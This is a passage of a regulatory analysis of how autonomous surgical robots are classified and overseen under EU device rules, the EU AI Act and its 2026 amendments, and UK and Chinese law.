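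*Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, examined ten surgical robots on the European or US market. All four teleoperated robots, including the da Vinci Xi, were in class IIb. The other six, which the surgeon and the machine move together, ranged from class I to class IIb.

One of the four, R-One+, drives instruments into the arteries of the heart. An invasive device made specifically for contact with the heart or its arteries is normally in class III. But the rules apply separately to devices that work together, so a catheter can be in class III while the robot that pushes it is in class IIb.

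A robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan also comes under Rule 9, and the rule's wording supports either class IIa or class IIb. The manufacturer could compare the robot to a powered drill and argue for class IIa. A notified body might reply that a cutter working close to nerves and blood vessels is potentially hazardous, which would put it in class IIb.

Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

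Rule 11 usually does not apply to the software inside a robot. Under a separate provision, software that drives a device falls in the same class as that device. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, concludes that Rule 11 applies only to software independent of any other device.

Software that advises a surgeon can therefore be in a higher class than software that controls a robot. For example, a stand-alone program that marks the bile duct on a surgeon's screen could be in class III, because a surgeon who trusts a wrong mark may cause irreversible harm. If the same image analysis instead steers a robot that cuts the tissue, it takes the robot's class, which may be only IIb unless Rule 22 also applies to the robot.

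### When a robot's perception counts as diagnosis

Rule 22 puts a powered treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

Defibrillators illustrate the effect of Rule 22. An external defibrillator that leaves the diagnosis to a doctor is in class IIb, while one that reads the heart rhythm itself is in class III, the highest class, although both may deliver the same shock. The guidance also puts semi-automatic defibrillators in class III, even though they wait for the rescuer to press a button. If Rule 22 covers surgical robots, one that proposes each stitch and waits for approval could therefore be in the same class as one that sews without approval. In the United States, by contrast, the approval step may be what makes 510(k)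 clearance possible.

The guidance describes a diagnostic function as one that uses physiological sensors and feedback to follow changes in the patient's state and continuously adjust a therapy. This description is manufacturers' best argument against applying Rule 22 to surgical robots, because a camera that tracks the edge of a piece of bowel measures where the tissue is, not how the body is working. The examples in the 2021 guidance include insulin systems, brain stimulators and anaesthesia systems, but no surgical robots.

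The opposite argument relies on the regulation, which has more authority than the guidance. Rule 22 introduces its examples with "such as", so other devices can qualify. The regulation also defines devices for diagnosis and monitoring broadly, including those that supply information for treating a condition. A robot that detects inflamed tissue and changes its plan arguably uses information in this way. One of the guidance's own examples, brain-computer interfaces that help severely paralysed patients control movement, also fits the narrow view poorly.

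The principle that the strictest rule counts does not resolve this, because it only helps once someone has decided that Rule 22 applies.

The answer probably depends on what the robot has to recognise. A robot that judges whether two ends of bowel are healthy enough to join, or where a tumour ends, makes a diagnosis in the ordinary sense. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, is harder to classify. It does not identify the tubes it clips, so its makers could argue that it makes no diagnosis. A version for patients would have to tell the tubes apart, but recognising normal anatomy is still quite different from diagnosing a disease.

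The coordination group revised its guidance in April 2026. The revision added a note on Rule 22, according to Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2021-24 guidance on classification of medical devices Rev.1* (2026). NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026) describes the changes as mainly clarifications.

| Robot | Main rule | Likely class | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teleoperated** | 9 | IIb | Little doubt, since all four in the survey were in this class |
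| **Follows a surgeon's plan** | 9 | IIa or IIb | Whether the cutter's energy is potentially hazardous |
| **Chooses its own actions** | 9, perhaps 22 | IIb or III | Whether interpreting camera images is a diagnostic function |

The manufacturer of a class III device must carry out a clinical investigation before sale, with some exceptions, such as modifications of an existing device. It must also provide a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance. Coste and colleagues regret that most surgical robots are exempt from the summary requirement because they are in lower classes. A class IIb robot still needs a clinical evaluation and a notified body's assessment, so a manufacturer could not avoid scrutiny of a learned policy by keeping it out of class III.

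### The AI Act's requirement of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of requirements. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A learned policy clearly qualifies as AI. The software that scales a surgeon's movements on a teleoperated robot may not, and a bone mill that follows an approved plan probably doesn't either, unless it uses machine learning for another task, such as interpreting the CT scan.

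Outsiders may struggle to tell which robots use AI or machine learning. Coste and colleagues selected robots that do, but 70% of the manufacturers did not explicitly mention either, and one manufacturer preferred the term "augmented intelligence".

Under Article 6, AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one is high-risk if the device must be assessed by an outside body. In practice, this usually means a device in class IIa or above. A self-directing surgical robot in either class IIb or class III would therefore be high-risk, but a class I robot generally would not. Coste and colleagues found one robot in class I, Maestro.

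The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep logs, among other duties. Article 14 is the most important for autonomy. It requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
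- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

The hospital must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A robot that proposes a stitch and waits for approval can meet most of these requirements if it shows the surgeon enough information to judge the proposal. The requirements are harder to meet under supervised autonomy. The manufacturer can fit a stop button and train surgeons to be aware of automation bias, but a fast robot may leave them no time to react. A surgeon also cannot reverse a cut, and the robot may have no safe state to stop in partway through one.

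### Whether an unsupervised robot could comply

On a strict reading, Article 14 of the EU AI Act rules out selling a robot that completes a task with no surgeon watching. The article requires effective oversight during use, and a surgeon who is not watching cannot notice a wrong movement or stop it. Reviewing a recording afterwards would not meet this requirement.

On the lenient reading, a surgeon might oversee the robot by setting its limits beforehand, responding to its alarms and checking the result. The article requires a system that people *can* oversee, but it does not say that someone must watch every second. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act's definition of AI also covers systems with varying levels of autonomy.

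Insulin controllers give some support to the lenient reading of Article 14. If the article required constant watching, an AI-based controller could not adjust a dose while its wearer slept, and lawmakers seem unlikely to have intended that. The requirement would cause a similar problem for ChestLink, which already reports some normal X-rays in Europe without a radiologist.

For surgery, though, the strict reading seems stronger. The wording about proportion can require more oversight as well as less, so a robot that can cause permanent injury within a second needs closer oversight than a controller whose errors develop over an hour. A robot doing a slow, reversible task, such as holding tissue, might comply without constant watching if a surgeon in the room could take over quickly. A robot that cuts near an artery with nobody able to intervene probably would not.

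Article 14 refers to a "level of autonomy" but does not define the term or adopt any of the 0-to-5 scales, so a manufacturer cannot show compliance just by declaring that its robot is at level 2 or 3.

### Dates and an unfinished reform

These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* both give these dates.

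Systems on the market before the deadline come under the new duties only if their makers later change the design significantly. For a company that launches a robot in 2027, it could matter a great deal whether retraining a learned policy counts as a significant change.

During the negotiations, EU lawmakers also argued about whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. The Act divides product laws into Section A and Section B. Makers of products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers instead write the requirements into the product's own rules.

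In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a bill to simplify the device rules. The Commission would still have had to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. A specialist at the certification company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the AI requirements would in effect move into the MDR's list of safety requirements. A duty of human oversight could therefore have survived in another form.

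The European Parliament backed moving medical devices out of Section A of the AI Act by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But member states wanted the AI Act and the medical device law to apply in parallel, and their view prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Omnibus deal of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices in Section A. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that the deal did exempt machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The maker of a surgical robot must therefore comply directly with both laws, unlike the maker of a factory robot with similar software.

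According to DLA Piper's *Digital omnibus and AI Act updates*, the Commission's version of the Omnibus confirmed that the assessment of a medical device under the AI Act follows the procedure in the device rules. A device covered by both laws therefore need not undergo two separate assessments, but the notified body must meet additional requirements under the AI Act.

The Commission's device bill is still in the legislative process and could change this arrangement. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expects lawmakers to resolve the overlap mainly through this bill. Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre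 la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, welcomed some of the changes but warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right. Parliament and the member states must agree on one text before the law changes, so a company developing a robot now does not know which rules will apply in 2028.

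### The United Kingdom

Neither Rule 22 nor the AI Act applies in Great Britain. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented older EU directives, use the same four classes and a similar rule on hazardous energy. They have no special rule for devices that diagnose and then treat, so a self-directing robot could be in class IIb whether or not its camera is considered to make a diagnosis. Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

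The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, has been looking for gaps in these rules. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies use real products to work through regulatory problems with the agency and the health service, though taking part does not amount to approval. The first products were all software, including a program that summarises radiology findings and one that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse. No surgical robot was included, but the questions these products raised about unreliable output and monitoring after sale also apply to learned policies.

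In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health organisations and clinicians, which is harder to do under supervised autonomy.

Researchers at King's College London have called for new device classifications, changes to licensing, and trials that measure both patient outcomes and how people and robots work together, according to epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026), which summarises their paper. They point out that regulators authorise a device as it is at the time, but some systems will keep learning afterwards. Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon on the team, insists that human surgeons must remain the chief decision-makers.

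### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) sorts devices into three classes and puts the control systems of surgical robots in class III, the highest. This applies even to a robot that only copies a surgeon's hand movements. Because no class is higher, the NMPA would have to address the additional risk of a self-directing robot through the evidence it requires.

Under principles that the NMPA published in July 2021, the class of AI software depends on what it does and how well established its algorithm is in medical use. Software with a new algorithm is in class III if it helps with a medical decision, for example by identifying a lesion or suggesting a treatment plan, and in class II if it only processes and measures data. Software with an established algorithm is classified under the ordinary device catalogue. Manufacturers can also refer to these principles for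 AI that is part of a larger device.

Like the EU's Rule 11, this test is stricter on software that influences treatment, even if a doctor makes the final decision. Unlike Rule 11, it also considers how new the algorithm is, so an algorithm could move to a lower class as regulators gain experience with it, even if its autonomy stays the same. The principles do not use a 0-to-5 scale.

In July 2025 the NMPA announced measures to support advanced devices, including medical robots and AI devices, and promised clearer rules on how to classify and name them.

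### What each jurisdiction makes depend on autonomy

None of these jurisdictions bases a robot's class on a numbered level of autonomy. The table lists the EU's two laws separately because autonomy matters differently under each.

| Jurisdiction | Teleoperated robot | What autonomy can change | Use of autonomy levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Class II, usually through 510(k) | Whether 510(k) remains possible, and what evidence the FDA requires | None |
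| **EU device rules** | Class IIb | Possible move to class III if the robot's own diagnosis guides treatment, even if a person approves each action | None |
| **EU AI Act** | Covered only if it uses AI | How much human oversight the design must allow, from August 2028 | Mentions a "level of autonomy" but does not define it |
| **Great Britain** | Probably class IIb | Evidence of safety, but probably not the class | None |
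| **China** | Class III | Evidence for the robot, and the class of separate decision software | None |
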